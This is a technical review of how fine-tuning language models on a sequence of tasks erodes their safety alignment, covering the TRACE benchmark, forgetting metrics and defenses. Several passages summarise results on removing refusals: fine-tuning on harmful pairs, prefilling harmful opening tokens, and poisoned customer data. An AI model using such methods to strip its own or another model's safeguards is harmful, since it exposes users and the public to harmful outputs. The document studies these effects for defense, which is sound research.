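# Safety Retention When Language Models Are Instruction-Tuned on a Sequence of Tasks

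## What sequential instruction tuning is and how it can cost a model its safety

Continual instruction tuning means fine-tuning one language model on a sequence of instruction tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. It usually starts from an aligned chat model, which its developer has trained on example conversations and human preferences to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A firm might tune such a model on meeting summaries in spring, code completion in summer and customer questions in autumn. After each round the model is better at the newest task, but it may also be worse at refusing harmful requests, even though the training data contained nothing harmful.

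Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, describe sequential instruction tuning as training an initial model $M_0$ on tasks $T^1, \dots, T^N$ in order. Only the data $D^m$ are available during training on task $m$, which produces the model $M_m$. Here $M_0$ is the base model, meaning the aligned chat model before the first task, although many papers use that name for the raw pretrained network. Plain sequential tuning uses only the task loss and does nothing to protect earlier behavior.

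The alternative to sequential tuning is to retrain on all the data at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, a benchmark of eight tasks learned in sequence, call this impractical because of the cost and the difficulty of getting good data. Alignment is in effect task zero of the sequence, but people who download a chat model don't get the developer's alignment data, so they can't include it in the retraining.

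### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a neural network on new data can badly damage what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. It happens because old and new skills share the same weights. Each training step changes the weights to lower the loss on the current examples, and that loss doesn't measure how the step affects the model's answers to other inputs.

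Luo and colleagues tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks (simplifying text, empathetic dialogue, asking questions, explaining, and writing headlines), then tested their general abilities outside those tasks. The reading-comprehension score of BLOOMZ-7.1b, an open multilingual model, fell from 48.8 to 33.1. On questions of domain knowledge, LLaMA-7b fell from 37.3 to 24.1. Alpaca-7b, which is LLaMA-7b after a round of broad instruction tuning, lost less, falling from 39.3 to 29.9. These models are old, but the experiment isolates the effect well.

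A lower score does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the skill. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, dropped from 100% to 0%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful instructions and trained the damaged model on those ten pairs, which brought the score back to about 99%. They call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it.

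This reading is plausible for safety but not proved. The ten refusals might have uncovered the old behavior, or they might have taught the model to refuse afresh, which takes very little training, as the next part shows. The clearest evidence that forgotten material can survive concerns facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on invented biographies and then on new biographies alone. Recall of some of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered without any old data in the training set, and only then eroded slowly. They propose that the new data first push all the old internal representations in one common direction, which hides the facts but can be undone by later training. Small changes specific to each fact then accumulate and cause the lasting damage. Nobody can tell hidden facts from damaged ones using a single accuracy score.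 Their experiments did not test whether lost refusals are mostly hidden.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

The later tasks give the model no practice in refusing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tuned two chat models on Python code, summaries of German news and school science questions. The right response to every request in such data is an answer, and a refusal would count as an error. The near absence of refusals is inferred from the tasks rather than counted. After plain sequential tuning, both models fulfilled more harmful requests than before in all six orders of the three tasks.

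Models sometimes lose their safety too quickly for lack of practice alone to explain it. The other part of the explanation is shallow safety alignment, a term from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). It means that alignment changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response, just enough to produce an opening such as "I cannot".

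In their experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no alignment, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead started the aligned chat model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

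If most of the protection depends on a few token positions, a small update can remove it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. Probabilities shifted most at the first tokens. Harmless data raised the share less, to 23.4% for Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, 15.4% for database queries, and 3.3% for grade-school mathematics. For Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the share barely changed on any of the three.

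An intervention by the same team supports the explanation more strongly than these correlations do. They changed the training loss so that the probabilities of the first five tokens stayed close to the aligned model's. After training on the dialogue summaries, the harmful share was 3.2% with this constraint and 23.4% without it, and the summary score was 50.1 with it and 51.7 without it. So in Llama-2 at least, drift in the first few tokens accounts for most of the damage from this task. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models, citing the 2024 work.

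### LoRA, the usual form of the update

Most of the sequential studies do not retrain all of a model's weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheap way to adapt large models. Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes it and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

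The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use a rank of 16. At that rank, for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. In practice, a constant also scales $BA$. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and use the result as an ordinary matrix, or subtract it again to recover the original.

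In a sequence, each task gets its own adapter, trained on top of the model that the previous tasks left behind. After task $t$ the matrix is

$$W_t = W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_tA_t$$

Freezing $W_0$ does not protect the alignment stored in it. For an input $x$, the layer now computes $W_0x$ plus $B_1A_1x$ and so on. The first term is unchanged, but the later terms can shift the sum along any combination of the few directions they span. If $x$ comes from a harmful request, that shift may be enough to change the first word of the response. Because the updates are low-rank, a designer has only a few directions to inspect or restrict.

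### Scoring the tasks

To see forgetting one has to test old tasks again after each new one. The standard record is a score matrix, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced together with the measures derived from it. The entry $R(t,i)$ is the score on task $i$ after the model has trained on task $t$. Here is an invented matrix for three tasks:

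| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 62 | 75 | – |
| After task 3 | 56 | 66 | 70 |

Overall performance (OP) is the average of the last row, here (56 + 66 + 70) / 3 = 64. The diagonal shows the score on each task just after the model learned it, and backward transfer (BWT) is the average change from the diagonal to the last row over the earlier tasks. Task 1 fell from 80 to 56 (−24) and task 2 from 75 to 66 (−9), so BWT is −16.5. A negative BWT means forgetting, and a positive one means that training on later tasks raised the scores on earlier ones.

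The formula in TRACE is slightly different, which matters when comparing papers:

$$OP_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R(t,i), \qquad BWT_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big(R(t,i) - R(i,i)\big)$$

In TRACE, Wang and colleagues divide by $t$, the number of all tasks, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide by $t-1$, the number of earlier tasks. On the invented matrix, dividing by $t$ gives −33 / 3 = −11. The gap is smaller over eight tasks, where a BWT of −7 by the TRACE formula is −8 by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's.

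Neither OP nor BWT is informative alone. A model that learns nothing and scores 20 on everything throughout has a perfect BWT of zero, and only its OP of 20 shows the failure. More importantly here, neither number measures safety. The model learned to refuse before the first row of the matrix, so refusal has no column and no place on the diagonal. Measuring its loss requires a row zero with the scores of $M_0$, which TRACE adds for general ability, instruction following and safety. Not all papers that use the benchmark include these scores in their headline results. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the eight TRACE tasks with more recent models, and its main table gives overall accuracy, BWT and the accuracy on each task. A model could do very well on all of these and have stopped refusing harmful requests.

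### Scoring safety

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfills, according to a judge that is usually another language model. A lower ASR is safer. Despite the name, most of the sequential studies test with plain harmful questions, not attacks. Over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Testers usually pick requests that only sound risky, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

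Suppose four models each get 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Invented model | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | ASR | ORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Tells the two apart fairly well | 6 | 9 | 6% | 9% |

Neither ASR nor ORR alone is enough to compare the four models. The first model has the best ASR but is useless, and the second has the best ORR but complies with every request, including harmful ones. An ASR of zero also does not show that a model refuses anything, since a model that answered every question with a broken line of Python would get the same score.

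Real models can come close to the first row. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed stored refusals and some examples of harmless compliance into each task's training data for Mistral-7B. The model's ASR fell from 52.1% before tuning to 1.0% afterwards, but its ORR rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. The recovery to 99% that Zheng and colleagues achieved with ten refusals does not rule out over-refusal either, because AdvBench contains only harmful instructions and a model that refused everything would score as high.

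Both rates depend heavily on the test. Before any further tuning, Llama-3-8B refused 4.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 72.4% of those in the hard part of OR-Bench, though both collections were made for the same purpose. The rates also depend on the judge, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that no human checked their judge's errors. Changes within one study are therefore easier to trust than differences between studies.

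### The families of methods

Most of the methods tested on safety come from continual learning, where they are used to reduce forgetting. Replay stores or generates examples of earlier tasks and mixes them into the training for each new one, as the survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) describes. Weight penalties add a term to the loss that grows as important weights move away from their old values, and distillation similarly penalizes changes in the model's outputs. Orthogonal updates move the weights only in directions perpendicular to those that earlier tasks rely on. Merging combines the weights of the tuned model with those of the base model or of models tuned on other tasks. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists merging among the ways to retain general knowledge. Data selection removes the examples most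 likely to do harm from each new task and leaves the training procedure unchanged.

Most of these methods were designed to preserve performance on task 1 while the model learns task 2. They aren't designed to protect refusals unless someone includes refusals in the store, the penalty or the set of protected directions. Even on ordinary abilities, their results are mixed. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat after the eight TRACE tasks and found that they often left the model worse at general abilities, including following instructions.

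## TRACE: safety and instruction following measured after eight tasks

Early benchmarks for continual learning in language tested only whether a model could still do the earlier tasks in its sequence. Wang and colleagues built TRACE because they thought these benchmarks no longer suited chat models. Most of the tasks were simple text classification, and developers had put several of the datasets into their instruction-tuning mixtures, so a model might already have trained on them. Few people were checking whether a chat model still followed ordinary instructions and gave safe answers after the sequence, so TRACE measured both. Instruction following fell badly. Wang and colleagues concluded that safety hardly changed, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado contradicted that result in 2026 on three of the same tasks.

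### Eight tasks and four ways to learn them

The team wanted tasks that were new to the models, hard for them, and different from one another. They chose eight, in this order:

| Order | Dataset | What the model must do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C-STANCE | Say whether a Chinese social-media post supports, opposes or is neutral toward a target | Accuracy |
| 2 | FOMC | Label a text on US monetary policy as dovish, hawkish or neutral | Accuracy |
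| 3 | MeetingBank | Summarize a city council meeting | Overlap with a reference summary |
| 4 | Py150 | Write the next line of a Python program | Edit similarity |
| 5 | ScienceQA | Answer a multiple-choice school science question and give reasons | Accuracy |
| 6 | NumGLUE-cm | Solve an arithmetic problem, answering with a number | Accuracy |
| 7 | NumGLUE-ds | Solve an arithmetic problem of another kind, answering with a number | Accuracy |
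| 8 | 20Minuten | Simplify a German news article | SARI, a text-simplification score |

Each dataset has 5,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Overall performance (OP) averages eight scores that don't share a unit, and the score on 20Minuten barely changes with training. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 39.5 on it with solved examples in its prompt but no training on the task, and 40.8 right after training.

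The team tested five aligned chat models: Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna v1.5, each with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Baichuan 2 with 7 billion. Vicuna is a different instruction tuning of Llama 2, so four of the five share a pretrained ancestor. There were four baselines:

- Full fine-tuning updates every weight on each task in turn, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The epochs (passes over a task's data) add up to 28 across the sequence.
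- LoRA trains only the adapters, at ten times that learning rate and for 40 epochs.
- Replay mixes 10% of the earlier data into each new task, together with examples from LIMA, a collection of questions and good answers drawn mainly from community forums.
- In-context learning changes no weights and puts six solved examples in the prompt.

The gap between the LoRA and full fine-tuning settings matters below. When the two differ in outcome, the adapter is only one possible cause.

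### Three measures of what the base model loses

TRACE's lasting contribution is a set of three measures that compare the tuned model with the base model instead of with itself after an earlier task. They have the same form:

$$\Delta R_t^G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(R_{t,i}^G - R_{0,i}^G\big)$$

$$\Delta R_t^I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R_{t,i}^I - R_{0,i}^I\big)$$

$$\Delta R_t^S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(R_{t,i}^S - R_{0,i}^S\big)$$

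The three metrics are General Ability Delta, Instruction Following Delta and Safety Delta, which use $M$, $N$ and $L$ test sets, respectively. In each, $R_{0,i}$ is the base model's score on the $i$-th test set and $R_{t,i}$ is the score after task $t$. A negative value means the model got worse.

Wang and colleagues report a numerical value only for General Ability Delta. For instruction following and safety, they had GPT-4 compare the tuned model's answers with the base model's and used the tuned model's win rate to approximate the delta. This comparison doesn't score each model separately, so there is no $R_{0,i}$ to subtract. Safety has only one test set, so $L = 1$.

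### Scores on the eight tasks

The table gives OP after the eighth task, with backward transfer (BWT) in brackets.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 55.5 (+2.6) | 56.6 (+0.4) | 55.3 (+0.2) | 56.9 (+0.6) | 51.7 (+1.1) |
| Full fine-tuning | 48.7 (−8.3) | 49.9 (−7.0) | 49.2 (−8.4) | 51.7 (−5.9) | 43.4 (−15.4) |
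| LoRA | 12.7 (−45.7) | 28.0 (−36.5) | 33.4 (−23.7) | 31.6 (−28.4) | 43.8 (−9.0) |
| In-context examples | 38.9 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 44.6 |

These BWT values were computed by dividing by seven, although TRACE's formula divides by eight. For Llama-2-7B-Chat under full fine-tuning, the seven changes add up to −57.8 points, and a seventh of that is the reported −8.3. They can therefore be compared directly with values from the original definition.

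Replay scores highest on every model, and LoRA scores lowest on all but Baichuan. LoRA's 12.7 on Llama-2-7B-Chat reflects forgetting rather than a failure to learn, since the model averaged 52.7 under LoRA when measured right after each task, compared with 55.9 under full fine-tuning. Most of the loss came during the last task, German news. The LoRA-trained model's scores on the seven earlier tasks averaged 34.0 before that task and 9.2 after it, with exactly zero on ScienceQA and both arithmetic sets.

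A zero on a multiple-choice test probably means that the model stopped answering in a form the scorer accepts, since a model that had only forgotten its science would still guess some answers correctly. Something similar happened under full fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 65.8 on FOMC after four tasks, 0 after ScienceQA, and 59.5 after the next task, without any further training on FOMC. ScienceQA teaches the model to add reasons to its chosen letter, and a scorer that accepts only a bare letter may reject every such answer. This fits what Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

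Task order matters a great deal. With ScienceQA last, Llama-2-7B-Chat ended with scores of zero on both FOMC and C-STANCE, overall performance (OP) fell from 48.7 to 32.9, and backward transfer (BWT) fell from −8.3 to −22.1. TRACE reports the chat tests only once, after the full sequence, so those results may owe as much to the last task or two as to the combined effect of all eight.

### General ability and the collapse in mathematics

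Six public tests measure general ability. GSM8K has grade-school math problems, BBH has 23 difficult reasoning tasks, TyDiQA has reading questions in eleven languages, and BoolQ has yes/no reading questions. The other two, MMLU (exam questions) and PIQA (physical common sense), count toward the delta in the last column but have no columns of their own.

| Model and training | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | BoolQ | General Ability Delta |
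|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, base | 26.08 | 40.23 | 23.47 | 70.55 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.49 | 30.11 | 33.23 | 77.89 | −2.58 |
| LoRA | 14.71 | 33.61 | 21.72 | 53.43 | −7.03 |
| Replay | 3.03 | 36.61 | 31.57 | 75.75 | −2.31 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, base | 43.14 | 49.70 | 27.65 | 81.50 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.12 | 19.47 | 32.27 | 82.08 | −13.32 |
| LoRA | 24.72 | 38.98 | 26.93 | 68.96 | −7.78 |
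| Replay | 2.96 | 36.52 | 32.52 | 82.45 | −9.30 |

TRACE's best-known result is the 13B model's drop in accuracy on GSM8K, but the paper gives two different starting points for it. The abstract and introduction report a drop from 28.8% to 2%. The results table and the detailed listing in the appendix both start at 43.14%, and neither includes 28.8%, so 43.14% is the better figure to cite. Accuracy collapses to about 2% in both versions, but the abstract understates the drop.

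The delta can hide a loss this large. Under full fine-tuning, the 7B model lost almost all of its mathematical ability, but its delta is only −2.58 because its scores on TyDiQA and BoolQ rose. The Chinese and German data in the sequence may have helped with TyDiQA. LoRA kept more than half of the model's mathematical ability, although it did clearly worst on the eight tasks. Replay did clearly best on those tasks but did not reduce the loss in mathematics.

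Some of this loss is probably another failure of format. Two of the BBH tasks ask yes/no questions, on which guessing should score about 50. After full fine-tuning, the 13B model fell from 92.4 to 4.4 on one and from 65.6 to 4.0 on the other. Lost ability alone would not push scores so far below chance. The arithmetic sets in the sequence train the model to reply with a bare number, but it needs to work through a problem first on GSM8K and BBH. When the team tracked BBH after each task, the score rose after ScienceQA, whose answers include reasons, and fell after the others. This led the team to its own method, described below.

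### How GPT-4 compared the answers

TRACE measured instruction following with two sets of open-ended prompts, 175 from Self-Instruct on topics such as email writing, social media and programming, and 300 from LIMA. It measured safety with CoNa, a set of 178 expert-annotated instructions that ask for hateful speech. It ran these tests only on the two Llama-2-Chat models.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 compared two answers to each prompt, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained its verdict. It judged which answer was more helpful for the first two sets and which was less harmful for CoNa. The team instructed it to ignore the length of the answers and had it judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. They don't explain how they counted a pair when the two verdicts disagreed.

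TRACE's instruction-following test therefore measures how helpful a model's answers are relative to the base model's. It does not check whether an answer obeys a specific constraint, such as a word limit. A model that has learned to reply in one line could lose most comparisons while doing exactly what the prompt asked.

Wang and colleagues show the results for the 13B model in a chart and give some further shares in an appendix. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2025) reports more numbers for the same baselines, which it compares with a new method. Each cell below gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses against the base model.

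| Published by | Training | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 12 / 30 / 58 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Replay | 15 / 31 / 55 | – |
| Nayak and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 14 / 34 / 53 | 0 / 98 / 2 |
| Nayak and colleagues | Replay | 10 / 18 / 72 | 0 / 88 / 12 |
| Nayak and colleagues | LoRA | 3 / 4 / 94 | 0 / 86 / 14 |

The origin of the lower three rows is uncertain. Nayak and colleagues label them as results for Llama-2-7B-Chat but don't state whether they ran the baselines themselves. In another table, their baseline scores match TRACE's to the decimal. That table also combines full fine-tuning's accuracy of 23.0 from TRACE's run with 500 examples per task and its BWT of −8.3 from the run with 5,000. So they copied at least some baseline numbers. If they also read the win rates off TRACE's chart, the lower three rows describe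 the 13B model, which might explain why the two sources disagree by 17 points on how often replay loses.

They agree that all three training methods made the model less helpful than it had been, and TRACE reports that LoRA was the worst. Replay did best on the usual measures of continual learning, with the highest OP of any method and a positive BWT. It still lost more than half of the comparisons, even though LIMA supplied both part of its memory and 300 of the 475 test prompts.

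### What 178 hate-speech prompts can detect

Most safety comparisons were ties, and from this Wang and colleagues concluded that safety was "largely unaffected" by the sequence. Whether that follows depends on what a tie means. Suppose GPT-4 judges only whether an answer gives the user the hateful text:

| Base model | Tuned model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Tie |
| Refuses | Fulfills the request | Loss |
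| Fulfills the request | Refuses | Win |
| Fulfills the request | Fulfills the request | Tie, unless one answer is worse |
| Refuses | Writes something useless | Probably a tie |

Ties then drop out of the change in attack success rate (ASR), leaving

$$\text{ASR}_t - \text{ASR}_0 = \text{share of losses} - \text{share of wins}$$

By this estimate, ASR on the CoNa prompts rose by about 2 points under full fine-tuning, 12 under replay and 14 under LoRA. The 2-point rise is small, but a model that used to refuse almost everything and now fulfills about one hate-speech request in eight is noticeably less safe, even though 88% of the comparisons are ties. The test is large enough to distinguish a 2% loss rate from a 12% one. With 178 prompts, an observed 2% corresponds to a true rate of roughly 1% to 6%, and an observed 12% to roughly 8% to 17%. Random errors by the judge are also unlikely to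 explain the losses, since they should produce wins too, and there were none.

Replay's result makes sense because the LIMA examples it stored are mostly ordinary questions with helpful answers, which give a model little training in refusing. Replaying them may even have reinforced the model's tendency to answer every request. A run without the LIMA examples would test this.

The last row of the table is the biggest problem for TRACE. An answer in garbled German isn't hateful, so the judge has no reason to rate it more harmful than a refusal. The LoRA model lost 94% of the helpfulness comparisons, and some of its safety ties may come from answers that were useless rather than safe. If so, 14 points underestimates how far its refusals had weakened. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether this happened.

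CoNa covers only hate speech, so its score would not change if a model started helping with malware or fraud. Its prompts are plain requests with no attempt to trick the model. It includes no harmless requests that sound risky, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. The two models tested also come from a family that began with very strong refusals, as Qi and colleagues' experiments showed for the 7B model. Vicuna and Baichuan were trained on the same eight tasks but not tested for safety.

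The ties rule out the possibility that the model fulfills most hate-speech requests after eight ordinary tasks. A moderate loss of safety is still possible, and the published shares for replay and LoRA suggest one.

### Reasoning-augmented continual learning

Reasoning scores rose after training on ScienceQA. This led Wang and colleagues to think that if training on bare answers teaches a model to stop reasoning, adding the reasoning to the training data might prevent it. Their method, reasoning-augmented continual learning (RCL), works in two stages.

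GPT-4 first writes a line of reasoning for every training example, guided by a prompt that experts drafted for each task and three examples they annotated by hand. The team checked the reasoning against the known correct answers and approved 94% of 100 outputs in a manual review. The model then trains on the tasks in sequence, as in plain sequential tuning, but each target answer includes the reasoning. The loss function doesn't change, and the method stores no examples from earlier tasks.

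With only 500 examples per task, Llama-2-7B-Chat reached an OP of 46.6 using RCL. Full fine-tuning without reasoning reached 23.0 on 500 examples and 48.7 on 5,000. In a separate test of training length, the same model reached 39.1 on 500 examples without reasoning after five epochs per task, so a fair part of the gap between RCL and the 23.0 baseline may come from how long the baseline trained.

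RCL did not stop forgetting either. Its BWT was −13.5, against −19 for the plain run on 500 examples and −8.3 for the run on 5,000. The summary table omits the minus signs, so these losses look like gains. RCL mainly helped the model learn better in the first place. On NumGLUE-cm, the model scored 69.1 right after training and 46.9 at the end, compared with 38.3 and 27.2 for full fine-tuning on 5,000 plain examples.

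The format problem also came back. Seven of the eight RCL prompts specify reasoning before the answer, but the Python prompt specifies the answer first. The model's score on FOMC dropped from 47.6 to 0.2 after the Python task, then rose to 56.3 after ScienceQA. Its score on C-STANCE, which also offers three options, didn't drop, so the order of answer and reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

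On GSM8K, RCL scored about 16, which was 12.7 points above full fine-tuning and 13.2 above replay, which both scored about 3. It was still 10 points below the base model. RCL had a smaller effect on instruction following. The RCL model won 20% of the comparisons with the base model, tied 30% and lost 50%, while full fine-tuning won 12% and replay won 15%.

Even these gains may come from training on less data. If the full and replay runs in that comparison used 5,000 examples per task, as in the main experiments, the RCL model trained on a tenth as much data, and fewer updates would leave it closer to the base model regardless of the reasoning. A run with 500 plain examples, judged the same way, would separate the two effects, but the appendix doesn't include one. The section on RCL has safety in its heading but gives no safety results.

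### Later studies on the same benchmark

TRACE became a standard test, but most later work uses its eight tasks and leaves out its chat tests. The exception is the study by Nayak and colleagues, which used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model.

Their method updates all the weights but restricts the direction of the updates. Before each task, it factors every weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into separate input and output directions with a strength for each pair. They assume that the strongest directions hold what the model already knows and that the weak ones are free for new tasks. During training, the method subtracts the protected part from each gradient:

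$$\nabla W_{\text{proj}} = \nabla W - U_{\text{high}}U_{\text{high}}^\top\, \nabla W\, V_{\text{high}}V_{\text{high}}^\top$$

This removes only changes that connect a protected input direction to a protected output direction. Changes from a protected input direction to an unprotected output direction remain, so the model's response to a familiar kind of prompt can still shift. No step in the method specifically targets safety, so it protects refusals only as far as they depend on the strong directions.

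After the eight TRACE tasks, the tuned model won 24% of the helpfulness comparisons with the base model, tied 56% and lost 20%. If the judging matches TRACE's, this is by far the best instruction-following result on the benchmark, with almost no loss. General ability held up less well than the paper's summary suggests. GSM8K fell from 26.1 to 7.7, but the General Ability Delta across the six general tests is only about −0.6, which hides this drop.

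The safety result is harder to believe. The tuned model won 18% of the comparisons, tied 78% and lost 4%. If the judge was comparing refusals with compliance, the base model must have complied with at least 18% of the hate-speech prompts, but Llama-2-7B-Chat rarely gives harmful answers in other tests. More likely, the judge rated some of the new refusals higher for their wording, or these verdicts and the baselines' came from different judging runs. Either way, the wins don't show that training on the sequence made the model safer.

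For newer models, only task scores have been measured after the eight tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that full fine-tuning gave a BWT of −13.9 on Qwen2.5-7B, −10.9 on Qwen3-8B and −17.1 on Llama-3.1-8B. All three forgot more than Llama-2-7B-Chat did in 2023, when its BWT was −8.3. The newer models were also trained for 40 epochs instead of 28, so the comparison doesn't show that they are more prone to forgetting, but it gives no sign that they are less prone to it.

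That study uses a variant of replay. After each task, the current model answers some stored prompts from earlier tasks, and the best-scoring answers go into the training data for the next task. With a store of 1% of the data, this improved BWT to between −2.0 and −2.9. The team say that preserving instruction following is the objective that matters in practice, but they don't test whether their method does this.

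Other studies have followed the same pattern. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) trains on the RCL version of the data in both of TRACE's task orders and measures task scores and general ability. *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) still uses Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B and measures OP and BWT. The tests of general ability seem to reproduce well. The base model's six scores in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* are all within one point of TRACE's. The chat tests have not been checked this way on a newer model, although they need only 653 prompts and a judge.

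## Standard continual-learning methods tested on safety after one update

Most studies that followed TRACE ranked continual-learning methods by task scores and left safety out. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods by how many harmful requests the model fulfills after tuning. It treats safety alignment as the first task and a customer's fine-tuning as the second, so it tests only one update and can't show whether small losses add up over eight. The study still matters for its breadth, as it uses the same data and safety judge to compare six standard methods and three defenses designed for fine-tuning.

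DER (Dark Experience Replay), which stores refusals together with the aligned model's output scores on them, ranked first. However, it only narrowly beat the best of the defenses, and models trained with it refused about one in eight harmless requests that sound risky.

### One alignment stage and one customer

The setting is a commercial fine-tuning service. A provider aligns a model, a customer uploads data, and the provider tunes the model on that data and hosts the result. The provider can't control what the customer uploads, but it controls the training and still has its own alignment data.

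Alssum and colleagues aligned the models themselves, training pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B on 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half were harmful requests paired with detailed refusals. The other half were harmless requests that looked harmful, included to keep the models from over-refusing.

The customer's data was 5,000 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, 5,000 movie-review sentences from SST2 to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python exercises. All runs trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for three epochs. In the clean condition, the data contained nothing harmful. In the poisoned condition, 10% of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers from the public dataset BeaverTails. These replaced task examples, so a poisoned math set had 500 harmful examples and 4,500 math problems.

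The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over three sets of harmful requests, and Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety classifier, labels whether each attack succeeded. The task scores come from 500 math problems, 1,000 movie-review sentences and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

The model tested here was aligned with ten thousand supervised examples, which affects how well the results apply to commercial chat models. After plain tuning on clean GSM8K data, this Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 66.0%. Meta's own chat version reached only 3.3% when Qi and colleagues tuned it on the same dataset. The test prompts, judges and training settings differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large. The alignment used here seems much more fragile than Meta's, so the methods had more damage to prevent than they would have in a well-aligned chat model.

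### EWC and LwF: penalties on weights and on outputs

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) slows down changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights. After alignment, the provider computes an importance $F_i$ for each weight. This is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, and in practice it is the squared gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over some training examples. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for a stable estimate on a small image task. The provider then keeps the importances and the aligned weights $\theta^{\text{safe}}$, and can put the safety data away. Training on the customer's data minimizes

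$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\, d_i^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance that weight $i$ has moved from its aligned value, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and two weights each move by 0.1. If the first has an importance of 100 and the second an importance of 1, the first move adds 0.5 to the penalty and the second adds 0.005. If each move would lower the customer's loss by 0.05, training will move the second weight and leave the first nearly in place. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tried giving every weight the same importance, and the network then had too little freedom to learn the second task.

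EWC can assign low importance to the parameters that matter for refusals, because a model that already fits its refusal examples almost perfectly has small gradients on them. In that case, $\lambda$ must be larger to compensate. Alssum and colleagues don't report the value they used, or whether the penalty applies to the LoRA matrices or to the full weights.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in a model's outputs rather than in its weights. Li and Hoiem (2016) developed it for image classifiers that must learn new categories when the old training images are no longer available. They recorded the old network's outputs on the new images before training, then penalized the new network for deviating from those outputs.

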